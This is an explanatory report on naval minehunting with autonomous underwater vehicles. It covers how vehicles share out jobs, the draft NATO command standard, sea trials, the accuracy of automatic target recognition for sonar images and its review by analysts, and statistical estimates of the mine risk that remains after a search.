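Planners can also combine the methods. In a second simulation, the central solver allocated 12 known jobs before launch, and the vehicles shared out three more that appeared during the mission. The four vehicles completed all 15 jobs under every communication condition, though this was a light workload. This combination suits the commander's order because people can plan the search jobs in advance and the vehicles can share out the identification jobs as contacts appear.

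### When a message is lost

Suppose A and B use the simple auction and A's claim to contact 1 never reaches B. B's list still shows both contacts as open, so B claims contact 1, which would take it 3 hours, rather than contact 2, which would take 6. Both vehicles now head for the same object. The duplicate inspection wastes up to 3 hours of B's time, and the vehicles could collide. More seriously, neither vehicle is going to inspect contact 2, which may be a mine.

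Repeating messages reduces the risk. If half of all messages fail at random, the chance that five copies of A's claim all fail is about 3%, but the real chance is higher because losses come in clusters. B could acknowledge the claim, but if the acknowledgement is lost, A won't know whether B received the claim. Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. According to a task-manager manual from MIT, a vehicle may receive other vehicles' bids before the message that announces the job.

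An auction of this kind ends when the vehicles' lists of winners stop changing, so it can end before the vehicles agree if messages stop arriving. *Dynamic Task Allocation* calls this false convergence. Its improved auction ran for an average of 12.7 rounds with good communications and only 4.5 with the worst, partly because vehicles that received nothing new counted the auction as finished. An operator should therefore not take a quick finish as a sign that the auction went well.

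The paper proposes a rule for settling duplicate claims to a job as vehicles near the target. A vehicle approaching its contact broadcasts its identity, the job and its remaining distance. If another vehicle nearby has claimed the same job, the closer one keeps it. If they are equally close, the one with the lower identity number keeps it. The other goes on to its next job, or returns to base if it has none.

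In the example, this rule would end the duplicate inspection but would not send a vehicle to contact 2. If A is closer to contact 1, B drops the job and returns home because it has no other job on its list. The team also needs a check for neglected jobs. For example, a job could reopen automatically if an hour passes without a progress report.

### Planned rendezvous

Vehicles can avoid much of this by meeting. *Results from the Robocademy ITN* describes a method called synchronous rendezvous, in which mine-hunting AUVs schedule meeting points during the mission. Three AUVs first search separate parts of an area. They then meet, share the positions of possible targets and divide the work again. In the paper's example, one vehicle goes back to inspect the targets while the other two split the remaining search area. How long the inspections take determines when they meet next.

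Meeting at close range makes messages more reliable and can let the vehicles exchange sonar images in seconds instead of hours. An operator can also check on the whole team at the meeting point. However, the vehicles lose time travelling and waiting. A detour of 1 kilometre each way at 3 knots takes about 22 minutes, or 9% of the time if the vehicles meet every four hours. If a vehicle fails just after one meeting, the failure may go unnoticed until the next.

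In simulation, vehicles using the method coped better with work that emerged during the search than vehicles whose jobs stayed fixed. *Results from the Robocademy ITN* doesn't say how much better, so it is unclear how often the benefit would outweigh the detours. The method probably suits minehunting much better than ASW, where contacts go out of date quickly.

### STANAG 4817 and C3MRE

CATL lets vehicles exchange jobs, but headquarters and warships also need to send orders and receive reports. STANAG 4817, a draft NATO standardisation agreement, covers command and control of uncrewed systems of all kinds. Trevethan's slides divide it into three volumes, on adapting national command systems, command and control between systems, and control of the maritime vehicles themselves. CMRE is lead author of the maritime volume, according to CMRE's *Maritime Unmanned Systems Enablers*. RMA's *Workshop*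 (2025), a notice from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, calls CATL the backbone of the standard.

Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO's MUS jigsaw* reported in October 2025 that the standard was in its final stages of development before possible ratification. No ratification appears to have been publicly announced since. Even if the standard is ratified, two navies could both adopt it and still be unable to assign every type of job to each other's vehicles, because NATO members can agree to implement a STANAG "in whole or in part, with or without reservation". Shephard's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement* reports that NATO has also looked at using AI to link different command systems, because standards committees work slowly.

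C3MRE (Command, Control and Communications for Maritime Robotic Exploitation) is the CMRE network that carries CATL messages and implements the draft STANAG. Participants publish messages to a central broker, a program that forwards them to other participants. C3MRE also uses the messages to build a common operational picture, a shared map of vehicles, contacts and job areas.

A vehicle can appear on this map without using CATL itself. Pailhas and colleagues explain that in 2022 some messages came from vehicles and others from the command systems that controlled them. German AUVs, for example, were connected through the command system on the research ship Planet. This is a sensible way to include older vehicles, but a vehicle connected this way can't claim CATL jobs on its own when it loses contact with the ship.

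### What the sea trials tested

The best-documented trials of CATL took place off Portugal in 2022, during the consecutive exercises REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger. MUSCLE's detections became identification jobs for BIONDo. *Dynamic Messenger 2022* (LePage, 2023) describes this as machine-to-machine tasking through CATL. C3MRE connected 30 participating systems from 11 institutions.

This showed that one robot's finding could become another robot's job at sea, which the commander's order depends on. But neither account gives the number of jobs passed on, the delay between detection and inspection, or the share of contacts that BIONDo found again. Neither compares the automatic handover with an operator doing it by hand, so the time saved is unknown. The connections also had gaps. LePage records that no targets came through C3MRE from an Italian team whose two AUVs and surface vessel could survey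 and report contacts.

Other trials involved more users and missions. *Experimental Demonstrations of CATL, the Collaborative Autonomy Tasking Layer* (Munafo, 2023) reports simulated and real experiments by institutes from ten countries and CMRE, covering mine countermeasures, ASW and submarine rescue. UDT's *Concept demonstration of a NATO ASW barrier with Maritime Unmanned Systems* (2025) reports that a later demonstration of a NATO submarine-detection barrier also used CATL.

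At REPMUS 2023, American, British and Dutch vehicles worked as one squad to search for targets and then go back to identify them. SeeByte (2023), which makes the Neptune autonomy software they used, called it the first such mission by operational units from several nations. But all the vehicles ran Neptune, so this was an easier test of interoperability than one where each country used different software.

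The exercises of 2025 were much larger, but the published results mostly cover how the vehicles reported to commands. Task Force X Baltic, a NATO experiment from 9 to 27 June, used more than 40 uncrewed systems at four locations from the Netherlands to Finland, mainly to watch for threats to shipping, undersea cables and pipelines. In March, a NATO officer quoted by UDT (2025) said the initiative had no established interoperability standards yet. By June, the vehicles were using the draft STANAG 4817 and C3MRE to send their positions and contacts to NATO commands, according to Naval News' *NATO's Task Force X Baltic Demonstrates Multi-Domain Response* (2025) and Janes.

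In September 2025, REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger connected more than 200 vehicles and sensors and processed several thousand messages a minute. According to CMRE's *Interoperability Technology Demonstrations*, the data sent in the STANAG 4817 tests included position, course, speed and contacts. Very little of this traffic can have travelled under water, because five vehicles taking turns on standard JANUS over 5 kilometres can send only about 14 messages a minute in total. The exercises therefore showed that C3MRE could handle a large network, most of it presumably linked by radio, satellite or cable. CMRE does not report how many jobs the network assigned, how many vehicles could accept one, or how often an assignment failed.

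REPMUS 2026 grew again, to 300 uncrewed systems and 36 navies (NATO, 2026). These totals are a poor measure of progress in tasking. A trial with five submerged vehicles that recorded every lost, duplicated and neglected job would be more informative than connecting another hundred systems.

### Approving, amending and cancelling jobs

CATL supports self-assigned jobs but doesn't specify whether a person has to approve them. A navy has to decide which types of job need approval and build that into its plans. The table shows where people could intervene in the example mission.

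| Stage | What a person can do | If the vehicle is out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Set the box, deadline and constraints, approve the search plan, and choose which jobs vehicles may claim | The vehicle keeps to the approved plan |
| New contact | Approve, postpone or refuse an inspection | Rules set before launch decide |
| Job under way | Change or cancel the job | The job continues until it ends, expires or meets an abort condition |
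| Rendezvous or recovery | Check results, reopen neglected jobs and assign new ones | A missed meeting shows that something is wrong |

The 2022 trials included one clear case of the operations centre changing vehicles' jobs. LePage reports that it sent new high-level tasks to the submarine-hunting group through C3MRE. For the handover from MUSCLE to BIONDo, neither LePage nor Pailhas and colleagues mention an operator approving each inspection. That matters little when the second vehicle only carries a camera, but mine clearance is also a standard CATL job type, and being able to send such a job is different from having the authority to order it. A navy could let vehicles claim inspections freely while blocking any clearance job that lacks a named person's approval. Who is legally responsible for a job that a vehicle assigned itself is a separate question.

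Cancelling is the least dependable form of control, because a cancellation message can get lost just as a claim can. The operator may then see the job marked "cancelled" while the vehicle carries on with it. The display should therefore show "cancellation sent" until the vehicle confirms the cancellation.

For riskier jobs, a navy could reverse the default and make each job expire unless an operator renews it. With a 30-minute limit, a vehicle that lost contact would stop within half an hour, even if an operator's order to cancel never reached it. But a harmless two-hour inspection would also stop if renewals failed to arrive. Expiry makes sense for jobs that could damage something, but for ordinary searches and inspections it would lose much of the benefit of using a vehicle that can work without contact.

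## Recognising a mine: software, second looks and human review

Before a vehicle can claim an identification job, a person or a program has to label something on the seabed as a possible mine. In the CMRE trials, automatic target recognition (ATR) software on the survey vehicle did this. Such software misses some mines and mistakenly flags many rocks, so navies can then send another vehicle to look more closely, have a human analyst check the results, or do both.

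### From echoes to a contact

Once the vehicle's computer has formed a sonar image, a quick detection program searches it for patches that stand out and cuts out a small picture of each. The later steps cannot recognise a mine that this program misses.

The acoustic shadow in each picture is often as useful as the echo, because its length depends on the object's height. If the sonar is 10 metres above a flat seabed, an object half a metre high and 50 metres to the side casts a shadow about 2.6 metres long (0.5 × 50 ÷ 9.5, where 9.5 is the sonar's height above the top of the object). A flat stone of the same width would cast a much shorter shadow.

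A classifier, usually a convolutional neural network, then gives each picture a score between 0 and 1. The network slides small numerical filters across the image. Early filters respond to simple features, such as a bright edge, and later ones to combinations, such as a bright curve with a shadow behind it. Developers train the network on pictures whose contents they know, adjusting the filters step by step to bring the scores closer to the right answers.

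A software score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of a mine. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, acknowledge that their training method produces poorly calibrated scores. If an operator sets the alarm at 0.5, only tests on known objects can establish how many mines score below that threshold.

The vehicle often passes the same object more than once, so another program merges repeated detections, accounting for navigation error. In an example from Dugelay and colleagues, 13 detections become six contacts, four real targets and two false alarms.

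A second look helps most when it differs from the first. Sand ripples cast shadows that can hide a mine, and a second pass at the same angle would probably have the same problem. Dugelay and colleagues simulated a survey in which the AUV detected ripples and turned its tracks to run along them, which reduced the shadows. A vehicle with a different sensor adds more independent evidence. Ocean Science & Technology's *IQUA Robotics Demonstrates Autonomous Survey Capabilities at REPMUS 2025* reports that a SPARUS II, the model on which CMRE built BIONDo, carried both a forward-looking sonar with automatic detection and an optical payload at the exercise.

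### CMRE's results from 2022

The 2022 trials off Portugal produced some of the few public figures for recognition software at sea. CMRE and the French defence procurement agency had developed a network that detects and classifies in a single stage. It runs eight classification networks over the whole sonar image, so no separate detector can discard a mine first. Pailhas and colleagues report that the new network gave 56% of the targets a score above 0.5, while the older detector found 28%.

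That is double the rate, but it still leaves 44% of the targets below the threshold. The paper doesn't give the number of targets or compare the two methods' false alarms, so some of the improvement may have come from flagging more objects overall. MUSCLE's processor couldn't run the eight networks while forming sonar images, so CMRE ran them offline, and the vehicle couldn't have used these results to send BIONDo to a contact. Processors have improved since then, so this limit may no longer apply.

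Another set of networks did run on MUSCLE in real time, though outside the main recognition chain. They estimated image quality and the object's shape as well as a mine score. Discarding contacts from poor images cut false alarms by about 20%, with a slight loss in correct classification. But the 20% is an average, and if the poor images all come from one corner of the search area, the filter could remove nearly every contact there. That corner would then look clear even though the vehicle had hardly searched it.

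The network correctly identified the shape of 64% of Manta mines, which are squat cones with the top cut off, and 48% of Rockans, which are low wedges. These percentages cover only the mines that the detector passed to the classifier. If the detector passed on 28% of the Mantas, for example, the vehicle would correctly identify 18% of all the Mantas it surveyed.

### Why most flagged objects are not mines

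Suppose a survey finds 1,000 objects, of which 10 are mines. The software flags 90% of the mines and 5% of everything else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other objects | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

On average the software flags about 58 objects, of which 9 (15%) are mines. It classifies about 95% of all objects correctly, but software that never flagged anything would classify about 99% correctly. If a second vehicle needs half an hour per inspection, checking the flagged objects takes 29 hours, including nearly 25 spent on harmless ones. Cutting false alarms by 20%, as CMRE's quality filter did, would save about five hours.

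One mine in 100 objects is not an unusually low rate. Moore, Hurt and Malof checked their training on a set of pictures with one target for every 159 other objects, though their main tests had far more targets, about seven in every 37 pictures. The proportion of targets in a test affects the published scores. If software finds 90% of the targets in such a test and 90% of its flags are correct, only about 28% of its flags would be correct where one object in 100 is a mine.

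### Learning from very few mines

Collecting sonar images of mines is expensive, so developers have few to train on. The collection in Moore, Vetaw and Malof (2026), *A Comparison of Data Augmentation Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks*, contained 1,660 targets among about 37,000 images. The researchers tried to extend it with altered copies, such as zoomed or rotated ones. They measured average precision, which reaches 100 when a network scores every target higher than every other object. Zooming raised one network's average precision from 75 to 85, and a combination of four alterations raised it to 86. The same combination did not help a second network, which scored 28 with it and 30 without. A training method that works for one network may therefore need retesting when that network is replaced.

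*Mine-JEPA* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used an even smaller dataset of 1,170 side-scan images containing 437 mine-like objects. Its network first learned general patterns from unlabelled sonar images and then learned to classify labelled ones. It recognised about 91% of the mine-like objects, compared with 88% for a general vision model trained on 1.7 billion images. In a separate test with three categories (mine-like objects, other objects and bare seabed), the other objects were the hardest to recognise, though the new network again did slightly better than the general model. The 91% comes from a test with only 86 images, so recognising one more or one fewer mine-like object would change it by about two points. The first stage of training also included the test images, without labels. The result is promising for small datasets but is not evidence of how well the network would perform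 on a new seabed.

CMRE's SEPIEX25 sea trial in 2025 collected more data to support automatic recognition with new sonar technologies, and 23 outside participants from seven NATO countries took part. CMRE gives no recognition rates from the trial. It is also developing a standard NATO format for exchanging sonar data, which could matter as much as any single trial because navies could then combine their small collections more easily.

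### Unfamiliar seabeds

A network learns whatever separates mines from other objects in its training images, including features unrelated to mines. If most of the training mines lay on smooth sand, the network may rely on the smooth background. On a new seabed, ripples add shadows, boulders resemble mines, and mud may half bury the real ones. A different sonar also produces different images.

Developers can measure this by training on some places and testing on another. Moore, Hurt and Malof had 500,000 pictures from three locations with different seabeds and water conditions. They trained each network on two locations and tested it on the third, using each location as the test in turn. Every network classified its training pictures almost perfectly. On the location left out, average precision ranged from 55 for a tiny network taken from earlier sonar research to 90 for the best large one.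 The advantage of large networks is notable because developers had often kept sonar networks small for fear that large ones would memorise the few available examples. But size alone didn't guarantee a good result, since one network with 303 million adjustable values scored only 67.

Even the score of 90 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each network's settings by its results on the test locations. They also didn't test the networks on new pictures from the training locations, so it's impossible to separate the effect of a new seabed from the ordinary difficulty of new pictures.

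*BenthicDINO* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a model trained on sonar images of natural seabed had to outline shipwrecks in Lake Huron recorded with a different sonar. After further training on labelled wrecks, it did better than several models trained only for that task, but worse than a model first trained on ordinary photographs. General sonar knowledge can therefore carry over to new places, but the model still needed labelled local examples, and a shipwreck is much larger than a mine.

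A navy arriving in a new area may have no such examples. Canada's defence research agency recommended that a person or a computer recalibrate the software on entering a new sonar environment (DRDC, 2013). The most direct check is to lay dummy mines, survey them and count how many the software flags, but a precise estimate takes a lot of dummies. If the software flags 18 out of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. Flagging 90 out of 100 narrows the range to 82% to 95%. Without dummies, a sudden jump in flagged objects per square kilometre is a useful warning of false alarms, but there is no similar sign of a fall in the share of mines found.

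### Retraining in days

The US Navy responds to new mines and new seabeds by updating its recognition software faster. It began Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military. Verdict reports that five companies supplied parts of a system to track, change and redeploy the software. After an exercise in late 2023, the Navy and the unit said an update took a few days instead of six months, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*.

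The project has grown quickly. Domino Data Lab, one of the companies, received a $16.5 million award in 2025, and Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that the work was expanding beyond mines. A contract worth up to $99.7 million followed in April 2026. A Domino executive says in Stone's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026) that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in the Strait of Hormuz in a week rather than a year.

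That is the seller's estimate, and the baseline varies. Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026) says that retraining used to take 12 months and loading the updated software onto vehicles another six, and that each step now takes six days. Much of the old delay came from tying software updates to hardware maintenance, so a large reduction is believable. But neither Domino nor Stone reports how many more mines the vehicles find after an update. Faster updates also help the Navy recognise a new mine only if someone has suitable images of it, real or simulated.

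### What the analyst does

Traditionally, a crew recovers the vehicle, copies its data and gives the images to trained operators. They examine the size and shape of each echo and its shadow, and mark the contacts that deserve a closer look. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) System* describes software that prepares this work by merging duplicate contacts and showing the operator how mine-like each one is. Reviewing images after recovery causes a delay, and the vehicle may be back on deck by the time an analyst asks for another view of a contact.

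Reviewing images during the mission avoids that. In November 2026 the survey company Bedrock announced that its AUVs now run recognition software at the end of each survey line, usually in under a minute. The vehicle then surfaces and sends each contact's position and sonar image ashore. According to Seapower Magazine's *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026), the process typically takes less than five minutes, compared with days to months for the usual office review. Analysts can view each image with or without the software's markings before accepting, rejecting or annotating the contact.

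This is a company press release and includes no accuracy figures. Surfacing after every line is easier for a commercial survey than for a navy trying to hide its vehicles. A vehicle that stays submerged can't send images over standard JANUS, which is too slow.

Bedrock uses the analysts' decisions to retrain its software. This should reduce false alarms, since every rejected contact becomes a new example of a harmless object. It does less to reduce missed mines, because analysts aren't sent pictures of objects the software fails to flag and so can't correct those mistakes.

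### People, software and the two together

Software can match an expert at the narrow task of classifying sonar images. Williams (2021), in *On the Use of Tiny Convolutional Neural Networks for Human-Expert-Level Classification Performance*, found that small networks equalled and sometimes surpassed a human specialist on images collected at sea. A tiny network's poor result in the three-location test suggests that such performance may not carry over to other data.

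Adding a person to the software does not necessarily improve accuracy. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 novices to find artificial mines inserted into half of a set of real sonar images. After some practice, participants were right 84% of the time without help. With software that was right 83% of the time, they scored 81% or 82%, depending on its settings. They could have reached about 90% if their errors had been unrelated to the software's and they had weighted its labels optimally.

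The study used two software settings with equal overall accuracy, one that missed more mines and one that raised more false alarms. Participants who didn't know which setting they were using tended to report more mines when the software flagged more. Those who knew the software's false-alarm rate kept a steadier standard for reporting a mine and trusted the software more, but they were no better at telling mines from other objects. Performance was significantly worse than unaided work only with the setting that raised more false alarms.

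Trained operators might catch errors that novices accept, but they could also dismiss correct flags, because real searches have far fewer mines. In the experiment, 79% of the flags from the alarm-prone setting were correct. With the same error rates and one mine per 100 objects, fewer than 4% would be. An analyst who rejects 25 false alarms in a row may start dismissing flags without looking properly.

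Dividing the images between operators and software may be better than having both judge the same ones. A Belgian study, *Underwater Threat Recognition*, compared expert operators and algorithms on images from real mine exercises, taking into account image resolution and seabed complexity. It concluded that each could make up for weaknesses in the other. A companion study, *Human in the Loop for Autonomous Underwater Threat Recognition*, divided the images between the operator and the computer using a map of seabed difficulty.

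### Reviewing every contact or saving time

A navy has to decide how many pictures its analysts will check. For the same 1,000 objects, suppose an analyst needs a minute per picture, recognises 90% of the mines and mistakes 20% of the other objects for mines. Suppose also that each inspection by a second vehicle takes half an hour and that the analyst's errors are unrelated to the software's.

| Method | Mines sent for inspection | Objects to inspect | Analyst's time | Vehicle time |
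|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect everything the software flags | 9.0 | 58 | None | 29 hours |
| Analyst first checks the flagged objects | 8.1 | 18 | 1 hour | 9 hours |
| Analyst checks all 1,000, and the vehicle inspects anything that either flags | 9.9 | 247 | 17 hours | 124 hours |

Having an analyst check only the flagged objects saves 20 hours of vehicle time but misses nearly one more mine on average, because the analyst can remove mines from the list but can't add any. The check therefore doesn't guard against missed mines, and it raises the risk to the ships that follow.

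Checking everything finds almost all the mines, but it takes more than four times as long as inspecting only the software's flags, even before counting the analyst's 17 hours. The figure of 9.9 is also optimistic, because the analyst and the software will sometimes miss the same mine, such as one half hidden in ripples, which is hard for both to recognise. This is more likely if the analyst can see the software's label before deciding.

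A random check of 100 of the 941 unflagged objects would be quick, but it would have only about a one-in-nine chance of including the missed mine. Concentrating on the difficult seabed, as in the Belgian work, makes better use of the time. If a fifth of the objects lie there, an analyst can check all 200 in under three and a half hours, preferably before seeing the software's labels. The map of difficult seabed has to be accurate, though, or the analyst will check the wrong objects.

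## Residual risk: deciding that a mined area is safe to enter

A search can miss mines no matter how carefully analysts and second vehicles check its contacts. Before ships enter the area, someone has to estimate the remaining risk and decide whether it is low enough.

### Coverage, clearance and residual risk

Coverage is the share of the seabed that the sensors have searched, while clearance is the share of the mines that the operation has removed. *Combining Model-Based and In Situ Performance Prediction* (Gazagnaire, Beaujean and Stack, 2007) defines clearance as the number of mines found divided by the number present at the start. In a real minefield nobody knows how many mines there were to begin with, so planners must estimate clearance from how well the sensors perform.

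Residual risk is the estimated danger to ships from mines that may remain. In *The Number of Mines is Less Than Infinity*, Rosenthal, a statistician at a US Navy laboratory, defines risk for one ship on one route as the probability that a mine damages the ship badly enough to end its mission.

Coverage, clearance and residual risk can differ a lot. A sonar may pass over the whole seabed while its software recognises only half the mines, which gives full coverage but 50% clearance. Clearing 95% of 100 mines leaves five, more than the one left after clearing 50% of two mines.

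### The P(y) curve and the spacing of tracks

A P(y) curve gives the probability that a vehicle detects and classifies a mine at each sideways distance y from its track. Yordanova and Gips estimated such a curve for detection by the onboard software when they tested MUSCLE off Tellaro, Italy, in September 2019. The blind strip beneath the vehicle reached 40 metres to each side. The probability was highest at about 70 metres and then fell as image quality declined. MUSCLE collected no data beyond 130 metres.

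These distances set the spacing of the tracks. If two tracks are 90 metres apart, each covers the other's blind strip, and together they search a band 350 metres wide. The next pair starts 260 metres beyond the second track. The method works only if the sonar's range is at least 120 metres, three times the 40 metres.

In the earlier example of a box 4 kilometres by 2, six such pairs would cover the whole seabed in 48 kilometres of travel. Tracks spaced evenly every 100 metres would also cover it all, but in 80 kilometres. The even tracks image about 80% of the seabed twice, while the pairs image nearly all of it only once. If each look finds 70% of the mines and the looks are independent, the pairs achieve about 70% clearance and the even tracks about 87%.

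Filling the blind strip with another sensor would save more time. *SAS Nadir Gap Coverage with Centimetric Resolution* (2020), a paper from the sonar maker Kraken, assesses lasers and multibeam echosounders for this. If they worked as well as the main sonar, single tracks could be 260 metres apart, and eight would cover the box. Using a longer sonar range may not save time. A synthetic aperture sonar can move no more than half the length of its receiving array between pulses, and it must wait longer for echoes from farther away, so doubling the range halves its top speed.

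Planners can also overestimate the range. In one of the Tellaro tests, Yordanova and Gips planned tracks for a range of 145 metres, 15 metres beyond where the sonar stopped collecting data. A fixed plan left 4.4% of the area uncovered. When MUSCLE could update its P(y) curve after each pair of tracks, it moved the remaining tracks closer together and left 0.18% uncovered. This required one extra track of about 400 metres.

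Adaptation helped less when the initial range was right. The number of tracks stayed the same, and in the worst-searched part of the area, roughly 30% of it, the estimated chance of missing a mine fell from 0.81 to 0.77. The average for the whole area didn't clearly improve.

### From a channel to a map

Older planning programs treat a search area as a uniform channel and calculate performance along a single line across it. This suits a straight shipping lane with the same seabed throughout. Brothers (2019), in *MCM planning and evaluation for a UxV Toolbox*, notes that the method can't easily represent changes along the channel or tracks that cross it at an angle. Suppose a sonar finds 90% of the mines in the sandy first half of a channel and 50% in the seagrass of the second half. The average of 70% is too low for the sand and too high for the seagrass, and every ship has to pass through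 both.

CMRE's 2022 planner calculates performance over a two-dimensional grid instead. It applies the P(y) curve to each planned track and combines the results at every point. It improves the plan with a form of simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the tracks and keeps those that improve the score. Simulated annealing also accepts some changes that lower the score, mostly early on, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre plan. The planner can space tracks unevenly where that gives a better result. Pailhas and colleagues don't report how much the planner improved on the older method in the trials.

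A map also shows gaps in coverage that an average clearance figure hides. Suppose a minehunting ship covers the whole area and finds 80% of the mines, while an AUV covers 85% of the area and finds 95% of the mines there. Overall clearance is almost the same, at 80% and 81%, but the AUV has left 15% of the seabed unsearched. Brothers, who works for the minehunting supplier ATLAS Elektronik UK, says planners have to decide whether such gaps are acceptable. They may be if ships can steer around them. Some gaps appear only during the survey, because a vehicle close to the bottom can't image the seabed behind a ridge. ATLAS has developed software that finds these acoustic shadows and marks them as missed.

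### Searching the same seabed twice

Suppose the number of mines in an area follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10. This is the standard model for objects scattered independently at random, though real minelayers often lay mines in lines. If a search removes each mine with probability 0.9, the number remaining is also Poisson-distributed, with a mean of 10 × 0.1 = 1. The chance that none remains is e⁻¹, or about 37%, so the search is more likely than not to leave at least one mine.

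A second search can help a great deal or not at all, depending on why the first one missed mines.

| Second search | Mines expected to remain | Chance that none remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 37% |
| Same sensor, with independent misses | 0.1 | 90% |
| Same sensor, when all the missed mines are buried beyond its reach | 1 | 37% |
| Low-frequency sonar that finds 60% of those buried mines | 0.4 | 67% |

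The low-frequency sonar has a lower success rate than the first sensor, but it is more useful than a second pass with the first sensor because it can find mines that the first sensor can't. If the first sensor had missed the mines because of random noise or an unlucky viewing angle, a second pass with it would be better.

To combine repeated passes, Yordanova and Gips multiply the chances that each pass misses a mine, which assumes that the misses are independent. On that assumption, three passes at 90% give 99.9% clearance and a 99% chance that no mine remains. But if the sensor can't detect the one mine in ten that is buried, the chance that no mine remains is still 37% after three passes. Real searches are likely to fall between these two cases.

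Sweeping is a second method that differs even more from the first, because it depends on a mine's trigger rather than its appearance. A sweep may set off a buried influence mine that sonar can't detect, and sonar may find a mine that is set not to respond to the sweep. Brothers proposes putting the results of hunting and sweeping on the same map. But the combined figure will be too optimistic if the software treats misses by the two methods as independent and some mines are both well buried and hard to trigger.

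### How a vehicle estimates its own performance

Vehicles can estimate their performance from the sonar data they collect, a method called through-the-sensor evaluation. Software measures features such as image sharpness, how well successive sonar pulses match, and seabed texture. A statistical model trained on real or simulated sonar data then uses these features to estimate the probability of detecting a mine at each location. Sæbø, a sonar researcher, argues that uncrewed minehunting needs such measures in real time because performance drops where successive pulses match poorly or the seabed is uneven.

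Image quality is hardest to judge on a featureless seabed. Geilhufe (2019) estimates sharpness from small bright points in the image, which blurring spreads out. Where the seabed has no such points, the method has to rely on data about how the image was made.

*A Bayesian Network Approach to Evaluating the Effectiveness of Modern Mine Hunting* (2021), by Canadian and Norwegian defence researchers, maps mine-hunting results in cells of 2 by 2 metres. In a 2013 survey off Elba, the estimated probability of finding a mine if one was there was high on smooth sediment, lower and more variable in seagrass, and low in the surf zone. The software combines this probability with the search results to estimate the chance that each cell contains a mine.

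The paper's main example is an area of 2 square kilometres with about 15 mines, searched by a vehicle that has a 90% chance of finding each mine. Before the search, the chance that a given cell contains a mine is 0.003%. A mine-like contact raises it to 21%, and identification as a mine raises it to 93%. If a robot then sets off a charge beside the object and observers see an explosion like that of a mine, the chance rises to 99.9%. If they watch and see no such explosion, it falls to 60%, and an inspection is worthwhile.

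Each cell with no contact has only about three chances in a million of containing a mine, but there are nearly 500,000 such cells, so together they contain about 1.5 missed mines on average. Suppose a ship travels the area's 2-kilometre length, and any mine within 60 metres, the blast radius used in the paper, would damage it. The 60,000 cells within that distance of its route contain an average of 0.18 missed mines, so the ship has a 16% chance of being damaged even if the navy has removed every mine it found.

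*Multi-phase performance evaluation for modern minehunting systems* (Midtgaard, Warakagoda and colleagues, 2019) also uses the cells to calculate the risk along a set route, including when a navy deliberately leaves some mines elsewhere. This can save a lot of work, since the navy doesn't have to clear the whole area to make a route safe. *Planning Safe Paths through Hazardous Environments* (2018) examines software that searches such a map for a safe path.

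The map can also show where to search again. Yordanova and Gips suggest sending a smaller vehicle with a simpler sensor to the weak spots while the main survey continues. Starting with the weak spots on the planned route would make sense. MUSCLE could calculate risk maps on board in the 2022 trials. How best to continue after covering an area once is still unsettled, and CMRE was studying this in 2025.

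CMRE's maps show the chance of missing a mine if one is there, so they still have to be combined with an estimate of where mines are likely to be. The estimated chance of a miss can also be badly wrong. At Tellaro, it averaged over 60% even though the seabed was uniform and easy to search. Yordanova and Gips thought the likely cause was a poorly trained performance model.

### When a search finds nothing

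Suppose intelligence suggests a 50% chance that an enemy laid five mines in an area, and a survey finds none. If the vehicle reliably finds 90% of mines, it would miss all five in only one of 100,000 surveys, so the area is almost certainly clear.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that mud or an unfamiliar type of mine has cut the vehicle's detection rate to 10%. At that rate, it would miss all five mines 59% of the time. If a survey finds nothing, the chance that the area is mined is nearly 11%, more than 10,000 times the earlier estimate. If a second survey with the same vehicle also finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 6.5%.

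Laying ten dummy mines would be more informative. If the vehicle found nine, its true detection rate would almost certainly be higher than 10%. But the dummies have to resemble the real mines, and finding dummies on top of the mud is weak evidence that the vehicle can find mines buried in it.

The conclusion also depends on how many mines people expected before the search. According to Rosenthal, some traditional risk models treat every possible number of mines as equally likely, which gives much the same results as expecting a quadrillion mines. That many mines, spread across the world's oceans, would be about 0.6 metres apart. Rosenthal proposes that planners state whether they expect few mines or many, and how sure they are.

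Knowing how many mines to expect can help a lot. If witnesses saw a boat laying mines, the boat had room for ten, and the navy has removed ten, the area is probably clear even if the sonar is poor. But if the boat made a second trip that nobody saw, the estimate will be dangerously low. Rosenthal proposes a statistical check that warns the commander when the expected number fits the search results badly.

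### Choosing how much risk to accept

Software can estimate the risk of a route, but a commander has to decide whether the reason for taking that route justifies the risk. Under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Barriers, Obstacles, and Mine Warfare for Joint Operations* (2016), the mine countermeasures commander plans the most efficient operation "consistent with the risk directive". The publication also lists ways to avoid clearing a minefield, such as sending ships around it or flying forces over it.

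In the 1991 Gulf War, US Admiral Stanley Arthur asked two analysts from CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, to calculate the danger from Iraq's drifting mines. They estimated about a 50% chance that a mine would hit one of the Navy's ships in the northern Gulf if the ships took no countermeasures, and they worked out how much various precautions would help. The admiral could use these estimates to choose between precautions, but how much risk the fleet's mission was worth remained a matter of judgment.

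The time available sometimes determines what level of risk is accepted. Craig (2020), in *A new risk model for mine counter operations*, recalls the clearance of the Khawr Abd Allah waterway in Iraq in 2003. Planners estimated that the work would take about four weeks, but they had 24 hours before a British ship was due to bring in humanitarian supplies. Whatever they could achieve in that time had to be defined as the acceptable level of risk.

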